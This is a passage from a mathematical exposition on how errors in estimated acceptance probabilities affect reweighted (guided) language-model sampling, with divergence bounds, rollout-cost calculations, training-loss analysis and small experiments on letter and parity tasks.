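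The table compares both versions with the bounds for κ = 1.1. The "largest ratio" rows contain the bounds that Meng and colleagues state for KL and Rohatgi and colleagues state for total variation.

| Quantity | General estimates, 100 tokens | Consistent estimates, any length |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p*‖q), largest-ratio bound | 19.3 nats | 0.19 nats |
| KL(p*‖q), Hoeffding bound | 0.45 nats | 0.0045 nats |
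| KL(p*‖q), actual value | 0.114 nats | 0.0011 nats |
| Total variation, largest-ratio bound | 43.7 | 0.44 |
| Total variation, Hoeffding bound | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| Total variation, actual value | 0.19 | 0.024 |

At 100 tokens, the other general bounds are 30.9 for T√(ln κ) and 3.1 for √(T ln κ). Only the Hoeffding bound is below 1.

The bound is still four times the actual KL divergence because the example uses only half of the spread that κ = 1.1 allows. Its error factors are 1 and 1.1, whereas the guarantee allows anything from 0.91 to 1.1. With the actual spread, w = ln 1.1, the bound w²/8 gives 0.1135 nats over 100 tokens, which matches the exact divergence to four decimal places. The total variation bound falls to 0.24, compared with a true value of 0.19. If the estimates after b were also too low by a factor of 1.1, the errors would span the full spread, and the divergence would be 0.4535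 nats against a bound of 0.4542.

Individual texts can be much further off than these averages suggest. Under q, the text of 100 a's is about 105 times as likely as it should be, and the text of 100 b's is about 1/130 as likely as it should be. Both texts are extremely rare under either distribution, so they contribute almost nothing to the divergence, but a proof that starts from the largest possible ratio still has to cover them.

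Rohatgi and colleagues use the example to prove that the total variation distance is at least a constant times ε√T, until the distance approaches 1. They don't specify the constant, but a normal approximation to the number of a's gives about 0.2 for small ε. The Hoeffding bound is about 0.5 ε√T, so both grow in proportion to ε√T and differ only by a factor of about 2.5.

Guaranteeing a total variation distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens requires estimates accurate to five parts in a billion under the bound T√(2 ln κ), but only to 0.6% under the Hoeffding bound. Even 0.6% is a high standard for a trained classifier. If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, even the Hoeffding bound exceeds 1 from the ninth token on. The actual distance can also come close to 1, since with ε = 1 it is 0.91 after 100 tokens in the three-letter example.

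Another example from Rohatgi and colleagues appears to contradict the Hoeffding bound, but its proof contains an error. In this variant, a text that contains a c gets a lower weight instead of a weight of zero. They claim that the divergence per token is at least proportional to the error on the log scale, whereas the Hoeffding bound limits it to the order of the error's square. Their proof uses the term for the letter a alone as a lower bound on KL(q‖p*). But the terms for letters that q makes too unlikely are negative, so dropping them overstates the divergence. For example, after a prefix that already contains a c, all three letters should be equally likely. If the estimate after a is too high by a factor of e^0.1, the probability of a rises from 0.333 to 0.356. The proof gives a lower bound of 0.022 nats for the divergence at this step, but the full sum is 0.0011 nats. Small errors therefore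 increase the divergence much less in this variant than the paper claims.

### How the error grows with length

The square-root growth depends on the kind of error. In the three-letter example, the total variation distance at a single token is 0.024. The single-token distance is the same if q gets the proportions right but gives 2.4% of the probability at every step to dead ends. After 100 tokens, only 9% of the texts drawn from this q have avoided every dead end, so the total variation distance is 0.91, compared with 0.19 in the original example.

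The two types of error differ in how easy they are to detect from a single text. One dead end proves that a text did not come from p*, whereas a slight excess of a's proves nothing until it is large compared with the ordinary variation in their number, which grows with √T. The guarantee with κ covers only errors of the second type.

Proofs that add up total variation distances step by step cannot make this distinction, so they give linear growth in both cases. *ETS* (2026) gives such a bound for a sampler that guides generation in separate steps, drawing a finite set of candidates at each and choosing among them by estimated weights. The bound combines the errors in the estimates with the error from using finitely many candidates, and it increases linearly with the number of steps. The paper warns against concluding that a single step, in which the sampler chooses among complete texts, is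 the most accurate. It also assumes the same limit on estimation error for all steps and leaves a finer analysis to later work.

The problem is older than language models. If the base model draws every symbol uniformly, V(s) is the fraction of completions of s that are acceptable, so estimating V amounts to approximate counting. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) connected approximate counting with approximate sampling for self-reducible problems, in which fixing the first symbol leaves a smaller problem of the same type. The satisfiability of logical formulas is one example. With a uniform base model, the reweighting rule chooses each symbol in proportion to the approximate number of acceptable completions after it.

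If every count is right within a factor κ, the probability of each complete text is right within a factor κ^(2T). That factor stays below a fixed limit for every text only if the relative error of the counts shrinks in proportion to 1/T. A limit on total variation is easier to meet, since by the Hoeffding bound the error only has to shrink like 1/√T. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the 1986 result as a reduction that amplifies errors, and they build on a later random walk that avoids this by sometimes deleting symbols.

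### Estimates that come one token late

In the three-letter example, the estimates were nearly right, and the distortion came from repeating their small errors. In a second example, Rohatgi and colleagues use estimates that lag one token behind, V̂(sa) = V(s). These contain plenty of information about the text, but they are the same for every next token a, so reweighting by them leaves the base model's distribution unchanged.

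Here the base model generates binary digits, each equally likely to be zero or one, and each text has a graded score of e raised to the number of ones in it. The target distribution is proportional to this score, so the probability of a one at every position is e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. With the late estimates, q still gives a one probability 1/2.

The error factors are 0.68 after a one and 1.86 after a zero, so every estimate is within a factor of two of the truth. Even so, KL(q‖p*) is about 0.12 nats per token and KL(p*‖q) is about 0.11. The logs of the error factors have a spread of exactly 1, so the Hoeffding bound is 0.125 nats per token, and these late estimates produce almost the largest divergence possible with that spread. After 100 digits, KL(q‖p*) is 12 nats and the total variation distance is above 0.98.

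With a pass-or-fail check, late estimates are also calibrated, which people often take as a sign of quality. An estimator is calibrated if, among the prefixes to which it assigns the value v, a fraction v of the base model's texts turn out acceptable. In the colour example, the late estimate after the first token is 0.30 for both red and blue, and 30% of all the base model's texts are acceptable. After a first red, the late estimate is 0.1 for both second tokens, and 10% of the texts that begin with red are acceptable. Although the estimates are calibrated at every position, q is still the base model, so 70% of its texts fail and its total variation distance from p* is 0.7.

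A late estimate, which gives every sa the value V(s), is always calibrated, because the average of V(sa) over next tokens is V(s). Assigning V0 to every prefix is also calibrated and gives just as little guidance. Recalibration cannot help, because it corrects each estimate using only the estimate itself, so candidates with equal estimates still have equal estimates afterwards. Estimates that are half the true value everywhere are badly calibrated, yet they induce exactly p*.

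Would the training loss reveal the problem? Hardly, if the texts are long. Compared with the exact values, a late estimator's expected squared error at each position is larger by the mean squared change in V over one token. These changes are uncorrelated, and together they take V from V0 at the prompt to 0 or 1 at the end. Their mean squares therefore add up to V0(1 − V0), and the average excess per position is

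V0(1 − V0)/T.

With V0 = 0.3 and 100 tokens, this is 0.0021. An estimator could come within 0.0021 of the smallest possible squared error and still leave the base model unchanged. Guidance depends on the differences between candidates after the same prefix, and in a long text these differences make up only a small part of what the loss measures.

### Where the estimates have to be accurate

The bounds so far assume that the factor κ holds at every prefix, which no learning method can guarantee. A guarantee on the average error is more realistic, and it is enough for some purposes, provided the average is over the right texts.

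For their sampler that can delete tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that at each length the average of V̂/V and the average of V/V̂ are both at most 1 + ε, over prefixes drawn from p*. The same condition gives a bound for ordinary reweighting. The divergence at a step is ln E[e(sb)] − E[ln e(sb)]. The average of a log is never more than the log of the average, so over prefixes from p* the first part averages at most ln(1 + ε). The second part, with its minus sign, is the average of ln(V/V̂), which is at most ln(1 + ε) for the same reason. Therefore

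KL(p*‖q) ≤ 2T ln(1 + ε).

This is the largest-ratio bound with an average condition instead of the uniform one. The quadratic bound does not extend in the same way because it requires a limit on the spread of the errors at each step.

Averages over texts from the base model give no such guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with uniformly random binary strings and graded scores. For strings of 20 digits, the score is zero unless the first ten digits are all zeros. The 1,024 strings that begin this way each have a score of 1/1024, except for one, whose score is 1 + 1/1024. That string has about half the total score, so p* produces it about half the time.

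Now let the estimates be exact for the first ten digits but not account for the special string afterwards. Base-model text rarely follows the special string far enough to encounter this error, so the average of V/V̂ over base-model prefixes is at most 1.001 at every length. Under the induced distribution, however, the last ten digits are fair coin flips, and the special string appears only once in 1,024 attempts. The total variation distance is about 0.5. With longer strings, the average error under the base model becomes exponentially small, but the distance remains about 0.5.

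An estimator that learns only from base-model texts can have this weakness, because its training loss is an average over those texts. *Q♯* (2025) raises this objection against earlier methods of guided generation and proposes a training procedure that collects prefixes from the guided model. In each round, the guided model writes a text up to a random position, the base model finishes it, and the program records the reward. The program then retrains the estimator on the data from all rounds so far. The labels remain correct even though the guided model wrote the prefixes, because V(s) depends only on how the base model continues from s.

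The procedure in *Q♯* targets a distribution that multiplies each text's base probability by an exponential of its reward, so failing texts keep a positive weight. *Q♯* proves that the procedure converges to this distribution if the estimator's model class can represent the true reward distribution. This guarantee would not cover the small classifiers that have to treat different prefixes as the same.

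KL(q‖p*) averages over prefixes from the guided model q, while KL(p*‖q) averages over prefixes from p*. These prefixes can differ considerably in the early rounds, when q may almost never generate some of the tokens that are likely under p*. Randomly switching to the base model helps because the first token after the switch is also sampled from the base model. A token that the current estimates make far too unlikely therefore still appears in the new data at its base rate.

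## Why small acceptance probabilities make errors large

The bounds on the divergence all assume a limit on the error factor V̂/V, but rollouts and trained classifiers tend to limit the difference V̂ − V instead. A small difference keeps the ratio close to 1 when acceptance is likely, but the same difference can make the ratio 2 or 0 when acceptance is rare. Rare acceptance is also when drawing whole texts until one passes takes longest.

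### Absolute and relative error

An estimate that is too high by η has the error factor 1 + η/V(sa). Suppose there are two candidate tokens with equal probability under the base model and acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The true conditional gives the second token probability 0.4706. If the estimate of that token's acceptance probability is too high by 0.001, the induced distribution gives the token probability 0.4709, and KL(p*‖q) is 0.0000002 nats.

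If the acceptance probabilities are instead 0.002 and 0.001, the true conditional gives the second token probability 1/3. Overestimating the second acceptance probability by the same 0.001 makes the two estimates equal, so the token gets 1/2. The divergence is 0.057 nats, almost 300,000 times as large as before. Underestimating it by 0.001 makes the estimate zero, so q assigns zero probability to a token that has probability 1/3 under p*.

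Overestimating both candidates' acceptance probabilities by the same amount still distorts their ratio, because renormalising cancels only a common factor. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001 and both estimates are too high by 0.001, the estimates are 0.003 and 0.002, and their ratio is 1.5 instead of 2.

### How many rollouts a small probability takes

The number of acceptable completions among n independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution, so the fraction V̂ has variance V(1 − V)/n. Dividing the standard error by V gives the relative standard error,

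√((1 − V)/(nV)).

When the acceptance probability V is small, the relative standard error of its estimate is about one over the square root of the expected number of successes. Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100 successes, regardless of the number of failures.

| V | Rollouts for a 10% standard error | Chance that 8 rollouts all fail | Chance that 1,000 rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
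| 0.8 | 25 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 43% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 92% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 99% | 37% |

Eight is a realistic number of rollouts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, used eight for each step of 180,000 mathematical solutions, and trained a verifier (a model that scores partial solutions) on the resulting success rates. The relative error of such an estimate grows as success becomes rarer, although rare success looks easy to estimate on their plot of variance against the true success rate, V. With eight rollouts, the variance falls from 0.031 at V = 0.5 to 0.00012 at V = 0.001, but the variance divided by V² rises from 0.125 to 125.

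Running more rollouts takes a lot of compute. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), generating eight completions for each of nearly a million solution steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. At that rate, the 100,000 rollouts needed for a single prefix with V = 0.001 would take roughly 290 hours.

Only some of the criticisms of rollout labels in research on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, matter for reweighting. *SCAN* (2025) argues that a model trained on these labels learns how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. *Beyond the First Error* adds that a wrong step can pass as correct because the completing model corrects the mistake later. Neither is an error for reweighting as long as the base model writes the completions, since V(s) is defined as the base model's own chance of success,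 including any such corrections. If a different model writes them, the labels estimate a different quantity, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that rollout labels are highly sensitive to this choice. Sampling noise is a problem for both process reward models and reweighting.

Some of these projects also turn the rollouts into a yes-or-no label. *SCAN* counts a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, the average of such labels is 1 − (1 − V)⁸, which is close to 8V when V is small. The factor of 8 cancels when candidates with small V are compared, so the rule barely changes their relative weights. It distorts larger values more. Acceptance probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.83 and almost exactly 1, which removes most of the difference between the candidates.

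### Getting more out of each rollout

Sun and colleagues prove that the plain fraction of successes has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate computed from the same pass-or-fail results. A better estimate must therefore be biased or use other information. They use results from the next step of the solution, which has eight rollouts of its own. Since V(s) is the average of V one step later, the fraction of successes there is also an unbiased estimate of V(s), and they replace the estimate at s with a weighted average of the two.

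How much averaging the two fractions can help depends on D, the variance of the acceptance probability over the possible next steps. The later fraction has variance V(1 − V)/n + (1 − 1/n)D, because it depends on which next step the model happened to write. If D is zero, the two fractions are equally good and averaging them halves the variance. If the next step completely decides the outcome, the best weighted average is worth only one additional rollout. With ideal weights, eight rollouts are therefore worth between 9 and 16. In the simulation that Sun and colleagues plot, they are worth about 10.

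In practice D is unknown, so the method fits a normal distribution to the values of the next step and tries a fixed list of weights. It changes the estimate only if the calculated variance goes down, and it calculates the old variance from the estimate itself. If all eight rollouts fail, as can happen when acceptance is rare, the estimate and its calculated variance are both 0. No average can have a lower variance, so the estimate stays at 0.

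On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised a verifier's accuracy in picking the best of 32 finished solutions from 23.6% to 25.8% when the verifier was built on Deepseek-math-7b-instruct. Accuracy stayed at 29.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Picking the best solution only requires the scores to be in the right order, whereas reweighting requires the right ratios between them.

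Another way to reduce computation is to stop each rollout after one step and let a trained value model judge the result. *ReST-RL* (2025) argues that this gives a smaller variance than complete rollouts judged by a reward model, because V varies less after one step than the final outcome does. The argument holds if both models are right on average and their errors have the same variance and are independent of the text. But a trained model usually repeats its error at a given prefix, and averaging over more rollouts does not remove a repeated error. A standard error of 0.01 that is harmless at V = 0.5 is also ten times the value itself at V = 0.001.

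Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events. They fed random tokens to small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, plain sampling almost always returns zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

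Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws from another distribution that produces the event more often. Each success is multiplied by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one, which keeps the estimate unbiased. For an acceptance probability V(s), the ideal distribution to draw from is p*, though the estimate is only needed when p* can't be sampled. Every completion drawn from p* would have the ratio V(s), so one completion would give the exact answer.

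Another option is splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, such as 0.001 = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and estimates each factor separately, starting each stage from the samples that passed the previous one. If the stages were independent, 10% accuracy would take about 2,700 samples per stage, or 8,100 in total instead of 99,900. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activations of small language models. Its estimates were often closer to the truth than those of the best earlier method based on activations. But splitting needs a score that shows how close a sample is to the event, and a check that only passes or fails finished texts does not provide one. The paper's version also samples activations from a fitted distribution, so errors in the fit can bias its estimates.

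### Why training barely corrects these errors

A classifier pools rollouts from many prefixes, which gets around some of the cost. But its training loss gives it little reason to be accurate where V is small. If the true value is 0.001 and the classifier answers 0.002, its expected cross-entropy loss is

0.001 ln(0.001/0.002) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.998) = 0.0003 nats

above the minimum. At a prefix with V = 0.9, the classifier would lose as much by answering 0.892. Training therefore treats a factor-of-two error at the first prefix and an error of less than 1% at the second as equally serious. With squared error the imbalance is worse, because the first mistake costs 0.000001 and the second about 0.00006.

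The problem would also be hard to detect with held-out data. The difference of 0.0003 nats is an average over texts whose individual losses vary much more, so it takes about 20,000 held-out texts that all start with this prefix before the difference is twice its standard error.

For small V, an estimate with error factor e costs about V(e − 1 − ln e) nats of cross-entropy. The factor V in front is what makes rare candidates unimportant to the loss. Wu and Hilton score their estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which has no such factor:

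V/V̂ − ln(V/V̂) − 1.

It depends only on the ratio, so doubling a probability costs 0.19 whether the truth is 0.4 or 0.0004.

This loss can also train a classifier from pass-or-fail labels. Let the label y be 1 for an acceptable text and 0 otherwise, and let the loss for an estimate v be y/v + ln v. The expected loss is V/v + ln v, which is smallest at v = V, and the excess over this minimum is the Itakura–Saito loss. If every label at a prefix is 0, the loss falls without limit as v approaches zero, but if the estimate is exactly zero, a single passing text makes the loss infinite.

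Wu and Hilton handled zero estimates by fitting a correction to each method's outputs, which requires the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu instead change the loss. They integrate |t − p|(t + ε)^(−α) over t between the true probability p and the estimate. With ε = 0, setting α to 0 gives squared error (up to a constant factor), and setting it to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Values of α above 1.5 penalize underestimates more than overestimates, and in their experiments the ranking of the estimators depended on α.

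They propose the loss for comparing estimators against known probabilities. Training with a loss of this type would change which prefixes a small classifier fits poorly when it can't fit all of them, but it would not add information. At a single prefix, squared error, cross-entropy and the Itakura–Saito loss are all smallest when the estimate equals the observed fraction of successes. If 1,000 texts contain one success, that fraction is equally noisy under all three losses.

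Calibration checks can also miss these errors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes many that sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. If a classifier predicts 0.002 where the true probability is 0.001, the gap in that bin is only 0.001, even though the prediction is twice the true value. Another metric in the review divides the expected number of successes by the observed number, which would give 2 here and reveal the error. But the metric uses totals over the whole dataset, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel and prefixes with high V supply most of the successes. It would have to be calculated separately for prefixes with low V, and a reliable value would again require about 100 successes.

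### From the base model's texts to acceptable texts

There is a second reason why a low training error can hide large relative errors: training averages over prefixes from the base model, and KL(p*‖q) over prefixes from the true conditional. The two distributions are related by p*(s) = p(s)V(s)/V0, since a prefix becomes more common under p* in proportion to its chance of acceptance. For prefixes of a given length with V above zero, this gives

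E under p* of ((V̂ − V)/V)² = Σ_s p(s) (V(s)/V0) (V̂(s) − V(s))²/V(s)² = (1/V0) · E under p of ((V̂ − V)²/V).

In the colour example, the only wrong estimate was 0.2 for red, whose true acceptance probability is 0.1. The right-hand side is (0.6 × 0.1²/0.1)/0.3 = 0.2. The left-hand side is also 0.2, because the relative error is 1 and a sample from p* starts with red with probability 0.2.

Converting the training error into the relative error involves dividing by V and by V0. The division by V turns absolute errors into relative ones. The divisor would be V², but prefixes with low V are less likely under p*, which cancels one power of V. The division by V0 comes from averaging over p* instead of the base model. The base model rarely generates the prefixes that p* generates, so errors on them hardly affect the training average.

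Suppose the acceptance rate is 0.01 and an estimator has a mean squared error of 0.0001 at every length, so its typical error is 0.01. Early in the text, where V is still close to V0, both factors apply. The mean squared relative error is 0.0001/0.01² = 1, so the estimates are typically off by 100%. Near the end, the texts that will pass have V close to 1, so only the second factor matters. These texts make up only 1% of the base model's output. If all the error falls on them, their mean squared error is 0.01, and their estimates are typically off by 10%.

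### The cost of rollout noise over a whole text

The identity also shows how many rollouts a whole text needs. Suppose that a program estimates every candidate at every step with n fresh, independent rollouts. For small errors, the divergence at one step is half the variance of ln e under p*, which is at most half the average of (e − 1)². The average of (e − 1)² over the rollout noise is the squared relative standard error, so the expected divergence at a step is at most about

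(1/2n) · E under p* of (1 − V)/V.

By the same change of distribution, the average of 1/V under p* is the share of base-model prefixes with V above zero, divided by V0. It is therefore at most 1/V0. Summing over T tokens gives

KL(p*‖q) ≤ T(1/V0 − 1)/(2n), to leading order.

With V0 = 0.01 and 200 tokens, keeping the divergence at 0.1 nats takes

n = 200 × 99/0.2 = 99,000

rollouts per candidate. A program that scores 200 candidates at each step would run about four billion rollouts to write one text. Drawing whole texts until one passes takes 100 texts on average, and the result is exact.

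Rollouts compare just as poorly with drawing whole texts at any small acceptance probability V0. The formula gives n ≈ T/(2 · KL · V0), while drawing whole texts until one is accepted takes about 1/V0 attempts. The ratio is T/(2 · KL), or 1,000 in this example, so the rollouts for one typical first token would include about 1,000 acceptable texts. Rollouts can be worthwhile only if many later estimates share them, as they do when the rollouts train a classifier.

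The bound can overstate the error. Independent noise has little effect where p* assigns nearly all the probability to one token. For example, multiplying the weight of a token with probability 0.99 by 1.1 changes its probability by less than 0.001.

It can also greatly underestimate the divergence, because it holds only if nV is large for every candidate that matters. Even with 99,000 rollouts, a candidate with V = 0.00001 gets an estimate of zero 37% of the time, and KL(p*‖q) is then infinite. Strictly speaking, the expected divergence is infinite for every n, since some acceptable candidate has a small chance of failing in all its rollouts.

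Such candidates also contribute much of the average in the bound. Near the end of a text, V is close to 1 for most prefixes from p*, but the average of 1/V is still 1/V0 as long as every prefix can be completed. The average stays that high because of a few texts that had almost no chance of passing but passed anyway. So the formula describes the noise at ordinary prefixes reasonably well, but the zeros need to be treated separately.

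### Error guarantees that are too weak

The average condition in the previous section limited the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ over prefixes drawn from p*. A learning method would more naturally come with guarantees on the difference V̂ − V, averages over base-model texts, or squared errors. In an appendix, Rohatgi and colleagues construct a counterexample for each of these guarantees.

Suppose we measure error as the difference between the estimated and true acceptance probability, V. The base model writes 40 fair binary digits, and only one string, the password, is acceptable. A prefix of length h that agrees with the password has V = 2^(h−40), and every other prefix has V = 0. The estimates are zero for the first 20 digits and exact afterwards. No estimate is wrong by more than 2^(−20), about one in a million, but the estimates contain no information about the first half of the password.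 A sampler has to guess those 20 digits, which takes about a million attempts. If the same construction is used for strings of H digits, the error is at most 2^(−H/2), while the number of attempts grows exponentially with H. Rohatgi and colleagues also point out that an absolute error has no fixed meaning when the scores are graded, because halving all the scores halves the error without changing the problem.

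Average ratios under the base model failed in the earlier example with 20 digits, where one special string held about half of p* and the estimates left it out. A better sampler would not help without access to the final scores. The estimates are the same whichever string is special, so the sampler's output would have to be the same too.

The last example shows that a small mean squared error in ln V̂ does not guarantee accurate sampling, even if the error is small under both p and p*. This is surprising because half the variance of ln e approximates the divergence at a step. Rohatgi and colleagues again use graded scores, so V is an average score, and the sampler has no access to the final scores.

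In a version with 20 digits, the base model starts with 0 only once in a million texts, and all later digits are fair. The true conditional starts with 0 half the time. If its first digit is 1, the later digits are fair, but if its first digit is 0, it follows a secret string, with a one-in-a-million chance of departing from it at each digit. The estimated acceptance probabilities are exact for every prefix that starts with 1. For any prefix that starts with 0, the estimate is the true acceptance probability of the secret string's prefix of the same length, even if the two prefixes differ.

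The mean squared error of ln V̂ is then at most about 0.018 under the base model, which rarely starts with 0, and at most 0.0018 under the true conditional, which rarely deviates from the secret string. But after a 0, both candidates have the same estimate at every step, so q chooses between them with equal probability. It produces the secret string about once in a million texts, whereas p* produces it half the time, so KL(p*‖q) is 6.6 nats.

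The errors here are far too large for that approximation. A prefix with one wrong digit gets an estimate about a million times too high. Such prefixes are so rare under p* that their squared logarithm, about 190, adds almost nothing to the average. But they raise the average of V̂/V under p* to about 260,000 by the last digit, so the condition on average ratios correctly excludes these estimates.

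### Adding a constant

The password example fails because an error of one in a million is huge compared with the acceptance rate. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore consider a limit that scales with the acceptance rate,

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε V0 at every prefix,

and show that a small repair makes it sufficient. Add εV0 to every estimate. The new estimate V̂' is never below V, so V/V̂' is at most 1 everywhere. It is also at most 2εV0 above V. By the change of distribution, the average of (V̂' − V)/V under p* equals the average of (V̂' − V)/V0 under p, restricted to prefixes that can still be completed, and this is at most 2ε. The average of V̂'/V is then at most 1 + 2ε, and the repaired estimates satisfy the condition on average ratios.

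For ordinary reweighting, the same steps give

KL(p*‖q) ≤ T ln(1 + 2ε).

This bound already includes the error from dead ends. Adding a constant gives every dead end a positive weight, but it also removes every false zero, which makes an infinite divergence finite.

The repair has three conditions. The first is knowing V0, though a rough value is enough if it is too high rather than too low. Using 2εV0 as the constant instead of εV0 only raises the 2ε in the bound to 3ε, but a constant that is too small may leave some estimates at zero or far too low. V0 can be estimated from rollouts that start at the prompt. If V0 = 0.01, about 9,900 rollouts are needed to estimate it to within 10%.

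The condition also has to hold at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether it would be enough for it to hold on average. Half of their proof would still work if the condition held only on average over base-model texts, but the half that shows V̂' stays above V would not.

For a divergence of 0.1 nats over 200 tokens, ordinary reweighting needs an ε as small as 0.00025. At V0 = 0.01 this allows an absolute error of 0.0000025, and reducing the standard error to that level at a prefix with V = 0.5 would take 40 billion rollouts. The condition is much stricter than necessary at such a prefix, because a relative error of a few per cent there would do far less damage than the same absolute error at a prefix where acceptance is rare. If the sampler can delete tokens, ε does not need to shrink with the length of the text.

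Adding a constant to every estimate is useful in practice even without the guarantee. For example, we can add 0.0001 to the estimates for the candidates with acceptance probabilities 0.002 and 0.001. If all the rollouts for the second candidate fail, its estimate is then 0.0001 instead of 0, so q still gives it a nonzero probability. The constant also introduces a small bias, since exact estimates would now have a ratio of 1.91 instead of 2. A larger constant increases the bias, and one much larger than all the estimates makes them nearly equal, so q becomes close to the base model's distribution.

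### When nearly every text is acceptable

If 99% of all texts pass, the unchanged base model is already close to the true conditional, with KL(p*‖p) = −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The harder distribution to approximate is then the one produced by the mirror rule, which conditions on an unacceptable outcome and weights each token by 1 − V(sa). This distribution shows how a mostly reliable model fails, and it includes the kind of rare harmful outputs that motivate Wu and Hilton's work.

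All the results for rare acceptance also hold for rare failure, with 1 − V in place of V. Candidates with acceptance probabilities 0.998 and 0.999 have failure probabilities 0.002 and 0.001, so an error of 0.001 can make the failure probabilities equal or reduce the smaller one to zero. The relative standard error of a failure probability estimated from n rollouts is √(V/(n(1 − V))). For V0 = 0.99, 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the leading-order formula gives about 10 rollouts per candidate for the acceptable conditional and 99,000 for the unacceptable one, though 10 is too few for any candidate whose own V is small. A classifier accurate enough for the acceptable conditional can therefore be useless for the unacceptable one.

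Some uses need both conditionals at once, for example to find the tokens that best separate acceptable from unacceptable texts. Dividing the first rule by the mirror rule removes the base probability:

p*(a|s) / p(a|s, unacceptable) = [V(sa)/(1 − V(sa))] / [V(s)/(1 − V(s))].

The log of this contrast is the log-odds of acceptance after the token minus the log-odds before it, where the log-odds of V are ln(V/(1 − V)). In the colour example, red has odds of 1/9 and the prompt has odds of 3/7, so the contrast is 0.26, which is also the ratio of the two conditional probabilities of red, 0.2 and 0.77.

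Errors in the contrast are therefore errors in log-odds. An overestimate of V raises V̂/V and lowers (1 − V̂)/(1 − V), so the sizes of the two rules' errors always add in the contrast. For example, estimating a value of 0.99 as 0.98 makes the odds wrong by a factor of 2.02.

A small absolute error η in V̂ changes the log-odds by about η/(V(1 − V)), which is large when V is near 0 or 1. The standard error of the log-odds from n rollouts is about 1/√(nV(1 − V)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 rollouts at V = 0.5 and about 100,000 at V = 0.001 or 0.999. Adding a constant to V̂ helps only when V is near 0. If every rollout passes, the estimated failure probability, 1 − V̂, is zero and needs its own constant, scaled to 1 − V0.

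## Experiments on small tasks where the true conditional is known

The examples so far used hand-made estimates or calculated the error from sampling theory. A trained network makes different kinds of errors, and measuring their effect on q requires knowing p*. This is possible if the task is small enough to list every acceptable text, or if acceptance is common enough to get a reference sample by drawing whole texts until one passes. Rohatgi and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind.

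### A trained estimator for the letter task

The base model again writes a, b and c with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no c. This time Rohatgi and colleagues estimated the acceptance probabilities with trained networks, one for each prefix length. Each network had one hidden layer of 128 units and was trained on the pass-or-fail results of 500, 1,000 or 10,000 base-model texts. The texts were 5 to 10 letters long. The program used the exact check for the last letter and restarted if the text already contained a c. Every output therefore passed, so the only possible error was in how often each text appeared.

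Under p*, all 2^T length-T strings of a's and b's are equally likely. For each N and T, the experimenters drew 10 × 2^T texts and computed the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from p*. They repeated the procedure, including training, 10 times. Ordinary reweighting had a higher divergence than a sampler that used the same kind of trained estimates but could also delete tokens, and the gap widened with length.

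The errors of an ordinary trained network distort q even on a task that is easy to learn, but we can't determine from this experiment how fast the distortion grows. If every token had an independent error of the same size, KL would grow in proportion to T and total variation in proportion to √T. Because the last letter is always exact, the number of distorted letters only rises from 4 to 9, so KL would rise by a factor of 2.25 under that assumption.

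Two other effects get in the way. The first is chance. Even an exact sampler would have a measured divergence of about (2^T − 1)/(2n) for n samples, which is 0.05 nats at every length used here. The constructed estimates with their 10% error produce only about 0.011 nats over ten letters, so a distortion of that size would be much smaller than the chance part. (Both samplers have the same chance part, so the comparison between them is still fair.)

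The second is that longer texts pass less often. With N = 500, the training data contain about 66 acceptable texts at length 5 but about 9 at length 10. This alone probably makes the estimates worse as length increases, so the divergence would grow faster than it does with errors of a fixed size.

Counting frequencies also limits the length of the texts, because the number of samples needed doubles with every letter. Averaging ln(p*(x)/q(x)) over texts sampled from p* would give KL(p*‖q) even for texts of hundreds of letters, with a correction for the share of attempts that end in a restart. Sampling from p* is easy here because each letter is a fair choice between a and b, and every probability the program uses to write a text is available.

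### Digits that are hard to judge in time

In the parity task, training produces late estimates. A text consists of M blocks of K binary digits. In each block, the base model chooses the first K − 1 digits at random, then writes 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. A text passes if every block ends in 0. With K = 4, for example, 011 is followed by 0 and 010 is followed by 1. The third digit therefore determines whether the block fails, but the failure only becomes visible in the fourth.

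To value the third digit correctly, a network has to compute whether the sum of three digits is even. Functions like this are known to be hard to learn by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. After the fourth digit, the network only has to detect a 1. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore expected a long phase of training in which the networks have learned the values at the end of each block but still give both options for the second-to-last digit the same value.

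In that phase q is no better than the base model. Sampling from q gives the wrong digit in half of all blocks, and an attempt cannot succeed after a wrong digit. KL(p*‖q) therefore grows linearly with length, by ln 2 per block, and reaches 5.5 nats for eight blocks. The probability of success falls exponentially, to one in 256 with eight blocks and one in 1,024 with ten.

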